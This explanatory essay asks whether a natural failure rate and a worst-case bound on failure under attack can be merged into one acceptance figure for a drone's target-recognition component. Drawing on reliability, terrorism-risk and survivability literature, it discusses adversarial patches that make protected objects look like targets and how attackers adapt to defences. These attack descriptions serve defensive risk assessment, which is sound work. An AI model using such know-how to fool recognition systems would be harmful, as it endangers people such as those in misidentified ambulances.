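# Can a natural failure rate and a worst-case claim about attack be combined into one risk figure?

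## The two claims and the formula that would join them

Some weapons use machine learning to recognise objects in images. Before a military fields an image-recognition component, it wants evidence of how often the component fails. Testers can run the component many times under ordinary conditions and estimate a failure rate. Security specialists can work out an upper limit on how likely it is to fail when an adversary tries to fool it. The standard formula for combining these probabilities multiplies the probability of failure under attack by the probability of attack, then adds the probability of a failure without an attack. It is less clear whether an official should accept or reject a weapon based on that sum.

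An official deciding whether to accept a target-recognition component for a drone might have two test reports. In the first, testers report no failures in 3,000 trials chosen to represent expected use. In the second, a security team concludes that the component fails with probability at most 0.30 under any attack on a stated list. An official who accepts the component also accepts its residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all protective measures. The official therefore needs an acceptance threshold, written τ, which is the highest value of a measure at which they still accept the system, but it is hard to choose that measure.

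A failure here means that the component labels a protected object, such as an ambulance, as a target. Overlooking a real target is also an error, and a commander will care about it, but it harms different people and needs its own figure. In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) separate the two errors in the same way for software that estimates shoppers' ages. They first require the software to catch every under-age customer in the test set, and then measure how often it inconveniences adults. The unit throughout is the engagement, which in this example means one occasion when the component has to label a protected object.

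### The natural failure rate

The natural failure rate, *r*, is the probability that the component fails in one engagement when nobody is attacking it. Nobody can observe *r* directly, but 3,000 trials without a failure support an upper bound on it. Dividing failures by trials would give an estimate of zero, which is not credible.

Suppose the trials are independent of one another. Then a component with failure rate *r* gets through *n* of them without a failure with probability $(1-r)^n$. The larger *r* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Raise *r* until the clean record has only a 5% chance, and that value is the 95% upper bound. Setting $(1-r)^n = 0.05$ and solving for *n* gives

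$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)},$$

which is the formula Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use to choose the size of their test sets. For *r* = 0.001 it gives 2,995 trials, so 3,000 clean ones are just enough. There is also a shortcut. Because −ln 0.05 is very nearly 3, and ln(1 − *r*) is very nearly −*r* when *r* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged it on surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero.

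Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that 95% confidence here means that software whose failure probability is worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. The 95% therefore describes the test procedure. To say that *r* itself lies below 0.001 with probability 95%, an assessor would have to start from a prior belief about *r* and update it. A best guess would also be lower than the bound. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5*n*) as an estimate for a clean record, which for 3,000 trials is about 0.00013, less than a seventh of the bound. The running example still uses *r* = 0.001 because the official wants a number that is unlikely to be too low.

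All of this depends on the testers drawing the trials from the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that the system will meet in use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates why with a toy classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. Both counted correctly, but on the mix of cats and dogs found in Germany the figure is 90.7%. Similarly, a trial set full of clearly marked ambulances in good light would make the drone look safer than it is.

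Independence matters at least as much. Salako and Zhao point out that failures can cluster, because a system may meet a run of similar inputs that all cause it to fail, and they warn that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". Three thousand frames from one afternoon over one village, for example, are far from 3,000 independent trials. Salako and Zhao's model includes the probability that one failure directly follows another. Suppose a component fails in 1% of engagements, ten times the bound, but its failures come in runs of ten on average. By their formula, it still has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Under independence, the chance would be less than one in ten trillion. So if failures do come in such runs, the clean record supports a bound of about 0.01, not 0.001.

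In the example, both of the testers' assumptions hold, but their result still covers only ordinary use. The profile they sampled from contains no hostile inputs, so another 30,000 trials from it would not include any either.

### The conditional worst-case claim

Attacks on image recognition are plausible. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on protecting object detectors that work from aerial images, treats patches on vehicles as a practical attack because attackers can put them on their own cars at a safe distance. In the running example, the adversary wants a protected object to be mistaken for a target, perhaps to provoke a strike that will discredit whoever fired.

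The conditional worst-case claim, *w*, is a limit on the probability of failure in one engagement, given that an attack from a stated set takes place, whichever attack in the set the adversary chooses. The stated attack set needs a definition in terms of the adversary's access, knowledge and resources. It might cover, for instance, everyone who can fix material to an object on the ground but who has no copy of the model and no way into the drone's software. If *A* is that set, the claim is

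$$P(\text{failure} \mid a) \le w \quad \text{for every attack } a \text{ in } A,$$

and here *w* = 0.30.

The words "for every" make the claim depend on the most effective attack rather than the average one. Imagine that *A* holds ten attacks, of which nine make the component fail 2% of the time and one makes it fail 30% of the time. The average over the ten is 4.8%, which would be the number to use if attacks arrived at random. But an adversary who knows which attack works best uses that one every time, so the component fails 30% of the time. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) contrasts asking whether any harmful alteration of an input exists within given limits with asking what proportion of alterations are harmful. It links the first question to security and the second to safety. A training method described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025)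 is designed for robustness "to most rather than to all perturbations". That is a reasonable aim when nobody is choosing the perturbation, but in the example above, a component could be robust to most of the attacks and still be vulnerable to the one an adversary would use.

Because 0.30 is a ceiling, the component may well do better under the attacks it meets. The ceiling applies only to one model and one list of attacks, so retraining the model or lengthening the list means establishing it again. The example also assumes that the ceiling is sound. As Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees*, a search that finds nothing worse does not prove that nothing worse exists.

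The figure *w* contains no information about how often attacks happen. The claim starts from "given that an attack takes place", so it holds equally in a war where the adversary attacks every engagement and in one where the adversary never attacks. In *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020) reject worst-case measures as general measures of risk for this reason. They argue that a general measure has to take the probability of each perturbation into account.

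### The merged figure

To supply the missing information, let *p* be the attack probability, the probability that an adversary attacks a given engagement. Either an attack takes place or it does not, so the law of total probability splits the chance of failure into two parts:

$$P(\text{failure}) = (1-p)\,P(\text{failure} \mid \text{no attack}) + p\,P(\text{failure} \mid \text{attack}).$$

The first conditional probability is *r*. The second depends on which attacks the adversary uses, but so long as they come from the stated set it cannot exceed *w*. Hence

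$$P(\text{failure}) \le (1-p)\,r + p\,w.$$

The right-hand side is the merged figure. It is an upper bound on residual risk, with the 95% confidence attached to *r*. Schwerdtner and colleagues had already defined the risk of deploying a model as a similar sum over scenarios, each weighted by its likelihood. Their example is a self-driving car in a city with regular fog and rain and a 0.1% chance that someone has tampered with a street sign.

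With *r* = 0.001 and *w* = 0.30, the merged figure comes out as follows.

| Attack probability *p* | Natural part (1 − *p*)*r* | Attack part *pw* | Merged figure | Share from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 | 23% |
| 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 0.0040 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.0300 | 0.031 | 97% |

As *p* rises to 0.1, the natural part of the merged figure changes little. The attack part exceeds it once *p* passes about 0.0033, or one attacked engagement in 300, and by *p* = 0.1 the merged figure is only about 3% more than 0.3 times *p*. At *p* = 0.01, another 3,000 clean trials would halve the bound on *r* but lower the merged figure only from 0.0040 to 0.0035. Revising the estimate of *p* from 0.01 to 0.005 would instead lower it to 0.0025, with no new trials. For any threshold τ between 0.0013 and 0.031, the official accepts the component if *p* is 0.001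 and rejects it if *p* is 0.1, on the same test evidence.

Using an upper bound for *r* is cautious here because the merged figure rises with *r*, but it is not cautious in every calculation. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss a newborn who tested positive for a metabolic disorder after the screening programme had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. When they used the rule-of-three bound for the false-positive rate, the probability that she had the disorder was 1.8%. With their best estimate of the rate, it was 5.3%, so the "conservative" bound understated the chance that she was ill. The bound also understates attacks' share of the merged figure, shown in the last column of the table. At *p* = 0.001, that share is 23% with *r* = 0.001 but 69% with Quigley and colleagues' estimate of 0.00013. An official who uses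 that column to decide where to spend money on protection should not use the bound.

### Valid, knowable, decisive

Three questions about the merged figure are easy to confuse: whether the formula is valid, whether anyone can know its inputs, and whether its output should decide acceptance.

The formula is valid because it follows from the rules of probability, and it assumes nothing about the adversary's motives. An adversary who reacts to the defence changes the value of *p*, but the formula still holds. Mistakes come from applying it incorrectly. For example, if the estimated chance of an attack is 0.01 per mission, and an attacker targets only one of a mission's ten engagements, then *p* per engagement is 0.001. Using 0.01 instead makes the merged figure three times too high. Attacks from outside the stated set are a worse problem. They need their own term, and since *w* does not cover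 them, the only safe upper bound on the probability of failure in that term is 1.

Whether the inputs can be known is a separate question. Trials give a bound on *r*. Security work gives *w*, though that figure is only as reliable as the work behind it. Nothing comparable gives *p*. A red team (specialists who play the adversary in tests) cannot measure it, because the team's attacks are scheduled. Past data are of limited help. In *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety*, a paper on computer systems that control physical machinery, Asplund, McDermid and colleagues (2018) observe that attackers invent and adapt, so they use attacks that the historical record does not contain. The 0.1% in Schwerdtner and colleagues' street-sign example is an assumption made for illustration.

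Suppose the official somehow knows that *p* is 0.01. Compare the component with a rival that fails in 0.4% of engagements whether or not anyone attacks it. Both have a merged figure of 0.0040. Without an attack, the rival fails four times as often as the original component. Under attack, the original may fail in 30% of engagements. If *p* turns out to be 0.1, the rival's merged figure stays at 0.0040 and the original's rises to 0.031. Even when the merged figures are equal, probability theory cannot determine whether the official should consider the two components equally good.

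There are four main positions on what the official should do. The first is to calculate the merged figure using the best available estimate of *p* and compare it with τ. The second also uses a single figure, but takes *p* and the choice of attack from a model of an adaptive attacker, one who chooses whether, when and how to attack based on what the defence does. The third is to set separate thresholds for *r* and *w*, so that a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on the other. The fourth is to leave *p* open and report either the merged figure over a range of attack probabilities or the break-even attack probability, *p\**, at which the merged figure reaches τ.

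## The case for a single risk figure

An official who refuses to put a number on *p* still has to accept or reject the component, and either decision implies an assumption about how often attacks happen. The rival component, with its constant 0.4% failure rate, has the same merged figure as the original when *p* is about 0.01. If the official only wants the system to mistake as few protected objects for targets as possible, choosing the original means acting as if the adversary attacks fewer than one engagement in 100, and choosing the rival means acting as if attacks are more common. Supporters of a single figure argue that since some weight on attack is unavoidable, the official should write it down so that colleagues can dispute it.

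Anyone who accepts values for *r*, *w* and *p* has to accept the sum as an upper bound. They may still reject the aim of minimising it, because the sum counts a misidentified ambulance as the same loss whether the cause was fog or a hostile patch. In *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) surveyed fourteen ways of modelling accidental failures and malicious attacks together, and asked whether it matters which of the two caused a disruption. The cause makes no difference to the people in the ambulance. An official might think it matters for other reasons, such as an adversary using the failure as propaganda. But a supporter of the single figure can count that as a larger consequence, give the attack term a heavier weight and still add the two terms.

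### A common scale for spending

Suppose a programme can afford one of three equally priced improvements. The table shows the merged figure for each, using invented values. The figure is an upper limit on the expected number of failures in 10,000 engagements.

| Improvement | *r* | *w* | Failures if *p* = 0.001 | Failures if *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.30 | 13 | 40 |
| Better reliability | 0.0005 | 0.30 | 8 | 35 |
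| Hardening against attack | 0.001 | 0.20 | 12 | 30 |
| Stronger hardening that costs reliability | 0.002 | 0.10 | 21 | 30 |

If *p* is 0.001, the programme should choose the reliability work, and the stronger hardening would do more harm than good. If *p* is 0.01, either kind of hardening lowers the ceiling twice as much as the reliability work. Separate reports on *r* and *w* would show that each option improves something, but not how to weigh the improvements against each other.

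The stronger hardening involves the same trade-off as the Locked Door Example, which Kolb and colleagues use to compare methods. A locked door keeps burglars out but traps people inside during a fire. A fire inspector and a burglary specialist could both assess the door correctly and give opposite advice, and the owner would still have to weigh fires against burglaries.

### Probability as a statement of knowledge

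*p* can be defended as a proper probability even though nobody can rerun a war a thousand times and count the attacks. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, justify the use of probability on the ground that all probabilities are conditional on present knowledge. On this view, *p* is harder to estimate than the probability of an equipment failure, but it is the same kind of quantity.

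The failure rate in the running example supports them. If the testers learn that failures come in runs, their bound on *r* rises, although the component has not changed. Similarly, an intelligence officer who learns that the adversary bought a stock of printed patches last year might raise *p* from 0.001 to 0.05, although the adversary has done nothing new. An assessor with no attack records can state a value for *p* by comparing it with a known chance. If they are equally willing to bet on an attack in the next engagement or on drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls in 1,000, their *p* is 0.01.

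For a single engagement, an assessor can also calculate the merged figure without knowing *p* exactly. The figure is linear in *p*, so only the average of the assessor's beliefs about *p* matters. Someone who thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1 can use the average, 0.0505, which gives a merged figure of 0.0161.

That shortcut works for one engagement but fails for some questions about a campaign. If the bounds on *r* and *w* are the actual failure probabilities, and *p* is unknown but the same across 100 engagements, the expected number of failures is 1.6, as the merged figure of 0.0161 implies. But an assessor who also uses that figure to calculate the chance of at least one failure gets 80%. The correct answer is 54%, the average of 12% if attacks are rare and 96% if they are common. So a single figure per engagement is not enough for an official who wants to know how likely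 the campaign is to avoid a mistaken strike.

The subjective defence shows that *p* has a meaning, but not that anyone's value for it is accurate. Two analysts can consistently put *p* at 0.001 and 0.1 and reach opposite decisions about the component. More trials would settle a disagreement about *r* but not this one, even setting aside the reply that attackers react to the defence. Ezell and colleagues may be right that *p* is only harder to estimate than *r*, but the difficulty is large enough to rule out a single risk figure.

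### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Terrorism analysts have used the same arithmetic to divide public money. *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, a 2005 report by the American research organisation RAND, breaks risk into three parts. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specified period, such as the annual probability of an attack on a city's football stadium with a radiological weapon. Vulnerability is the probability that damage occurs, given the attack. Consequence is the size and type of the damage. Multiplying the three gives an expected annual loss, such as deaths per year. In the running example, *p* corresponds to threat and *w* is an upper bound on vulnerability.

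RAND wanted to help the Department of Homeland Security divide grants among American cities. If analysts overestimate the threat to every city by a factor of ten, each city's share of the total stays the same, and so does its grant. But the same error in *p* can reverse an acceptance decision, where an official compares a merged figure with a fixed threshold.

Even for sharing out grants, the RAND analysts distrusted best estimates. They warned that a best estimate may be unlikely to be correct, which makes its precision "misplaced". They recommended combining several sets of assumptions into one description of risk, designed to avoid the worst errors across many possible futures. They ran simulations in which the true risks differed from the estimates by up to a factor of ten. They also found that neither the methods nor the data existed to estimate how well different security measures reduce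 risk. The table of improvements above assumes that the programme knows how each option changes *r* and *w*, but RAND's finding suggests that such knowledge may be scarce.

### Military calculations that multiply hostile and natural causes

Military analysts already combine the enemy's actions with the properties of their own equipment. In the study of aircraft survivability, the National Academies give the standard formula

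$$P_K = P_H \times P_{K/H},$$

where *P*<sub>H</sub> is the probability that a weapon hits the aircraft during its mission, *P*<sub>K/H</sub> is the probability that a hit destroys it, and *P*<sub>K</sub> is the probability of losing the aircraft. If the chance of a hit is 5% and a hit destroys the aircraft 40% of the time, the chance of losing it is 2% per mission. Over 50 independent missions, that builds up to 64%. Designers can reduce either factor, by making the aircraft harder to hit or by making it better able to absorb a hit, and the product shows which change would save more aircraft.

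The discipline grew out of heavy aircraft losses in the Vietnam War, according to *Aircraft Cyber Combat Survivability* (Bryant, 2021), a tutorial that extends the same two factors to cyberweapons used against aircraft in flight. The US Defense Department still teaches the approach in DSIAC's four-hour introductory course, *Aircraft Combat Survivability 101*. A Norwegian model, described in *Optimisation of Flare and Chaff Programs* (Hovland, 2006), also includes errors by the aircraft's own equipment. It expresses the probability of surviving a mission as a function of the rate of missile attacks, the probability that the warning system detects a missile, and the system's rate of false alarms. False alarms presumably matter because they can use up flares that the crew will need later.

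Nuclear planners use a longer chain, called damage expectancy. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Targeting Terms for Engineers and Scientists* introduces the term to technical staff. Damage expectancy is usually the product of four probabilities: that the weapon survives until launch, that it works, that it penetrates the enemy's defences, and that it then does the required damage. Survival and penetration depend largely on the enemy, while whether the weapon works depends on the weapon itself.

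As an illustration with invented values, suppose the four probabilities are 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85. Then

$$0.90 \times 0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.85 = 0.55.$$

Raising reliability from 0.90 to 0.95 would increase damage expectancy to 0.58, while raising penetration from 0.80 to 0.90 would increase it to 0.62. A planner can therefore compare spending on better components with spending on evading defences. Supporters of a merged figure want to be able to make the same comparison for the drone.

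However, errors that are tolerable in planning averages would ruin an acceptance decision about rare failures. If the true probability of penetration is 0.70 rather than 0.80, damage expectancy falls from 0.55 to 0.48. The planner can compensate by assigning a second weapon to the target, which would raise the expectancy to about 0.73 if the two weapons succeed or fail independently. The official deciding on the drone works with failure probabilities in the thousandths, where a plausible error in *p* can multiply the figure several times over, and cannot undo a strike on an ambulance by sending a second drone.

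Damage expectancy also leaves out the hardest probability, how likely a nuclear war is, because it starts from a decision to launch. The four factors describe what happens once the fighting has begun, and in that respect they resemble *w* more than *p*. The Center for Naval Analyses' *The Theoretical Basis of the Code 50 Nuclear Exchange Model* (1971) similarly derives the mathematics of penetration, damage and kill probability for a war game that allocates weapons to targets.

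Aircraft survivability is a closer precedent, because the probability of a hit during a mission includes the chance that the enemy attacks. Air forces that fly thousands of sorties can compare their predictions with their losses. A new component has no such record, and in the drone example a successful attack may look like an ordinary error unless someone finds the patch afterwards.

### Risk scores for machine-learning models

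Three technical methods go further and calculate a joint figure from a model of the system. The one closest to the running example comes from Schwerdtner and colleagues. They take images that represent expected use, disturb them, run the model on the results and score the damage that each output would cause. Averaging the damage within each scenario gives a set of risk values, and the final figure is a weighted sum:

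$$\hat\rho = \sum_i \alpha_i \hat\rho_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

The weighted sum equals the total failure probability when there are two scenarios, "no attack" with weight 1 − *p* and "attack" with weight *p*, and every failure has a damage score of 1. The main reason for the weights is that a very harmful disturbance that almost never happens deserves less attention than a milder one that happens regularly.

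To test the method, Schwerdtner and colleagues compared 20 neural networks trained on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They disturbed the test images with random noise, simulated rain and fog, changes such as rotation and altered brightness, and three algorithms that construct adversarial images. One change to the training objective made the networks much more resistant to adversarial images but left them about as vulnerable to the other disturbances. Adding random noise to the training images improved resistance to random and adversarial disturbances by similar amounts. An engineer needs the weights to decide how much the first change is worth, since it helps only against attacks.

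Whoever deploys the model must supply the attack probability for this method. Schwerdtner and colleagues did not estimate one for their experiment, and they calculated the final scores as a plain mean of the individual risk values. If the mean gives equal weight to the four families of disturbance, attacks have a weight of one quarter, 250 times the 0.1% in the same paper's street-sign example. The experiment shows that engineers can calculate the scores and use them to rank networks, but the researchers did not compare the scores with failures in any real deployment.

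### Attack-fault trees

Safety engineers often work backwards from a hazard with a fault tree, a diagram that links the hazard to its possible causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. Security engineers draw attack trees in the same way, with an attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. An attack-fault tree combines the two by treating a successful attack as a possible cause of failure.

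Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, illustrate this with a drone that crashes into a person. The drone may have a damaged rotor, with probability 0.7 in their deliberately simple example, or its trajectory may go out of control. Loss of control follows from a miscalculation, with probability 0.2, or from lost messages. An attacker can cause messages to get lost by identifying the components that receive them, with probability 0.1, and then flooding those components with traffic, with probability 0.8. The attack needs both steps, so it succeeds with probability 0.08. If all the causes are independent, the chance of a crash is

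$$1 - (0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.92) = 0.779.$$

Without the attack branch, it would be 0.760.

The 0.1 and 0.8 are the probabilities that each step succeeds, so the calculation assumes that someone is attempting the attack. If someone attempts it in only one flight in 100, the attack branch has a probability of 0.0008 and the total falls back to 0.760. An attack-fault tree therefore needs an attack probability just as the merged figure does, and a reader can easily overlook a missing one when a diagram shows a number at every branch.

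Combining the trees raises another problem at the OR gates. Kolb and colleagues explain that fault-tree analysts calculate the probability that at least one cause occurs, whereas attack-tree analysts take the largest probability among the branches. The second rule makes sense for an attacker who will pick the most promising route. But in the drone example it would give a crash probability of 0.7, the probability of the damaged rotor, so the attack would not affect the result. Kolb and colleagues conclude that the interaction between safety and security is "still ill-understood", and that existing methods mostly merge older ones without adding ways to represent that interaction.

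Pekaric and colleagues built software that generates attack-fault trees from the programs running on a drone and public lists of their known flaws. It takes attack probabilities from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public score for how likely someone is to exploit a given flaw. The software converts a score *s* into a daily rate of −ln(1 − *s*)/30, which treats the score as covering 30 days and the risk as constant over time. A score of 0.1 therefore means an average wait of 285 days before exploitation. But Pekaric and colleagues describe the score as covering the twelve months after a flaw becomes public. Spreading the same 0.1 over twelve months would give an average wait of nine and a half years.

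The score also describes exploitation anywhere, by anyone, so it does not estimate how often a particular enemy will attack a particular drone. Pekaric and colleagues chose not to model specific attackers because that would require manual work by experts. A list of software flaws also would not help much with the running example, where the adversary attaches material to an object on the ground and never touches the software.

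Pekaric and colleagues evaluated the software by timing it on a laboratory quadcopter and holding a two-hour workshop with seven experts. Six rated the overall approach relevant or very relevant. One said it was applicable, and the other six were neutral on that question. One participant doubted whether anyone should rely on the calculated figures, because many successful attacks are never publicly recorded. Pekaric and colleagues advise treating the results as relative indicators for comparing configurations of the same system. That is a sensible use, but it gives an official no absolute value to compare with τ.

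### A copula for hardware faults and cyberattacks

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate assumes that the causes are independent, which may be wrong when an attack can trigger a fault or a fault can weaken a defence. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025) accounts for this dependence with a copula, a function that takes the separate probabilities of two events and returns the probability that both occur. If the events are independent, the copula multiplies their probabilities. Stronger positive dependence raises the result, up to the smaller of the two probabilities.

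Their system is a driver-assistance unit in a connected car. For hardware faults, they use a standard lifetime distribution and the 12.5-year service life from the unit's documentation. For cyberattacks, they multiply a rate of attempts that grows over time by the probability that each attempt succeeds. They fitted the rate to data from a hacking contest in which 48 teams attacked driver-assistance systems over 72 hours. The contest recorded 161,559 attempts in the first 56 hours, while the fitted curve gives about 2,700. That is close to the per-team average of about 3,400, so the curve may describe a single team's effort.

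No team succeeded, so Li and colleagues had to assume a success probability, which they set at 0.00003 per attempt at the start. Applying the rule of three to the recorded attempts would give an upper bound of about 0.00002, which is below their value, but attempts by people who learn as they go are hardly independent trials. The assumption has a large effect. In one of their simulations, the probability of a security failure reaches 44% within 200 hours, compared with 0.18% for a hardware fault.

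The "joint failure probability" in this model is also a different quantity from the merged figure. Li and colleagues calculate the chance that a hardware fault and a security failure both happen within a given time. An official who is worried about either one needs

$$P(\text{either}) = P(\text{fault}) + P(\text{security failure}) - P(\text{both}).$$

In the same simulation, going from independence to strong correlation raises the chance of both failures from 0.08% to 0.18% but lowers the chance of at least one from 44.2% to 44.1%. Stronger dependence therefore makes the joint probability look worse even though the risk of any failure falls slightly. For the drone, an analyst can add the two terms of the merged figure without a copula, because no engagement can fall under both.

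Li and colleagues also reproduced the accelerating attack on one of the contest's driver-assistance units to check that it was feasible. The results on joint failure come from mathematical proofs and simulation. No dataset records cyberattacks and hardware faults together in the same component, so Li and colleagues tried a range of values for the dependence between them instead of estimating it.

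## The objection that attackers respond to the defence

All of these methods fix the attack probability before the calculation begins. An adversary can then study the drone, and what they learn may change whether, when and how they attack. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, made this objection to the formula US agencies were using to decide which infrastructure to protect against terrorists. He argued that the formula ignores correlations among its three factors, and that assigning a probability directly to an intelligent opponent's actions can produce ambiguous or mistaken estimates. He proposed predicting the opponent's best response to each possible defence, then choosing the defence that does best against that response.

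### An attacker who does research

Ezell and colleagues had defended attack probabilities as statements of present knowledge. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that attackers act on their own knowledge, which may differ from the defender's. In their main example, an attacker has the resources to strike only one of two targets, such as two port cities. Both sides initially believe that an attack would succeed with probability 0.3 on target A and 0.6 on target B. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget on one target, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split it, which cuts the deaths at either target to 200,000.

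A defender who reasons from the shared beliefs expects the attacker to choose B. The attack probabilities for A and B are then (0, 1), and the defender should spend everything on B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. With probability 0.6 the answer is yes, and the attacker goes ahead. With probability 0.4 the answer is no, and the attacker tries A instead, where the chance of success is still 0.3. The attack probabilities are now (0.4, 0.6). Defending only B saves 540,000 expected lives, while splitting the defence saves

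$$0.6 \times 800{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000.$$

If the attacker can research both targets, and prefers A when both attacks would work, the probabilities become (0.3, 0.42). In the remaining 28% of cases neither attack would work, so the attacker does not attack. Brown and Cox calculate the expected savings for the middle row of this table, and the same arithmetic gives the savings for the other rows.

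| What the attacker can research | Attack probabilities (A, B) | Lives saved by defending B | Lives saved by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | (0, 1) | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Target B | (0.4, 0.6) | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Both targets | (0.3, 0.42) | 378,000 | 576,000 |

The defender knows the same facts about the two targets in every row. The attack probabilities differ only because the attacker knows more in some rows than in others.

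Brown and Cox add that the defender's risk is lowest in the last row, because that is the only row where the attacker sometimes gives up. The last row does have the fewest attacks, but it doesn't have the fewest expected deaths. With no defence, the expected toll is 600,000 in the first row and 720,000 in the last, where the attacker strikes less often but never fails. Better information can therefore lower the probability of an attack while raising the risk.

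A supporter of subjective probability can account for this example. Suppose the defender thinks there is a chance *q* that the attacker can research B, and that otherwise the attacker can learn nothing useful. Splitting the defence then saves 480,000 + 96,000*q* lives, which is more than 540,000 once *q* exceeds 0.625. The example therefore counts only against one careless way of choosing attack probabilities. But the defender still needs a value for *q*, which is no easier to find than the attack probability was.

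Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. This is right about attacks that no analyst has thought of, but it goes a little too far, since an analyst can suspect that the adversary has tested a patch without knowing the result. Brown and Cox also defend their toy examples by arguing that one counterexample disproves a general claim. That is correct, but a counterexample does not show how often the formula misleads people in practice.

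### An attacker who waits for fog

The probability that an attack succeeds, given that one takes place, can depend on the attacker's patience, which the formula does not include. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who watches conditions from day to day and strikes only when the chance of success reaches a chosen level. A patient attacker sets the level high, waits longer and succeeds more often.

For the drone, suppose that the probability of failure under attack is 0.05 in clear weather, which covers 90% of engagements, and 0.60 in fog, which covers the other 10%. The average is 0.105. If *p* is 0.01, an analyst who multiplies the averages puts the attack part of the merged figure at 0.00105. But an adversary who makes the same number of attacks, all of them in fog, produces an attack part of

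$$0.01 \times 0.60 = 0.006,$$

which is nearly six times as large. This is the correlation between threat and vulnerability that Cox had in mind.

Using a true worst case for *w* fixes the problem. If the stated attack set lets the adversary choose the weather, *w* has to hold in fog, so it is 0.60 and the merged figure already includes the 0.006. A security team could get this wrong by using the strongest patch in every trial but drawing the weather from the operational profile. The team would then report 0.105, an average over conditions the adversary can choose.

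The adversary's timing also slightly affects the natural part of the merged figure. The term (1 − *p*)*r* assumes that the engagements without an attack are a fair sample of expected use. If the adversary prefers clear days, the remaining engagements contain more fog than usual and may have a natural failure rate above *r*. An official can avoid this problem by using *r* + *pw*, which is a valid bound regardless of when the adversary attacks. At *p* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.001, this adds only 0.00001 to the merged figure.

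Records of past attacks can mislead in the same way as averages over the weather. Brown and Cox invent a history in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B attacks. A defender would naturally protect against type A. The attackers, however, know that they have elite and ordinary members:

| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite members | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
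| Ordinary members | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups do better with type B. Type A looks more dangerous only because the elite members have nearly always chosen it. If a new defence against type A pushed everyone into type B and these success rates held, the overall rate would rise from 29% to 49%. A worst-case figure is again a better guide, because it measures how well the most capable attacker could do with each type. That figure is 50% for A and 91% for B, although eleven attacks are weak evidence for the second number.

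### An attack probability that depends on the design

No improvement in *w* deals with the other fault, which is that *p* may change when the design changes, or when the adversary learns something about the design. Let *d* stand for the design together with everything the adversary knows about it. The merged figure is then

$$(1 - p(d))\,r(d) + p(d)\,w(d).$$

New tests can update *r* and *w* but not *p*, and an analyst who reuses the old *p* assumes that the adversary does not respond to the defence.

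The hardening option from the previous section lowers *w* from 0.30 to 0.20. With *p* fixed at 0.01, the attack part of the merged figure falls from 0.003 to 0.002. But suppose the adversary wants three mistaken strikes per 1,000 engagements, for use as propaganda. If the component fails as often as *w* allows, this takes ten attacks before the hardening and fifteen after it. The attack probability then rises to 0.015 and the attack part stays at 0.003, so the hardening only makes the adversary do more work. A different adversary might decide that fifteen attacks are too many and give up, which would reduce the attack part to zero even though the test evidence is the same.

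Disclosing a risk ranking can also change which attack occurs. Brown and Cox describe experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns the ranking might avoid the top two, expecting the defender to be ready for them, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail. That leaves the attack ranked third. Another attacker, unsure what will work, might trust the experts and choose the attack they ranked first. The experts' top prediction would then come true even if the ranking had been generated at random.

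Similarly, if a military reveals that it accepted the drone without protection against patches because it expected few attacks, it could give the adversary a reason to start printing patches. But Brown and Cox point out that a defender may also reduce the threat by revealing credible information about its countermeasures, and that nobody can deter a random equipment failure.

### What the National Academies rejected and accepted

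The US Department of Homeland Security's first bioterrorism risk assessment, completed in 2006, ranked 28 disease agents by risk. It used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step from the decision to attack to the eventual casualties. Dozens of experts supplied probabilities for steps such as choosing a target, choosing a pathogen and acquiring it. According to a 2008 review by the National Academies, the analysts multiplied the probability of each scenario by its consequences and combined the results for each agent. They then divided the results by a constant so that the average risks added up to 1. Because their report did not show the constant, readers could see which agents ranked highest but not how large any risk was.

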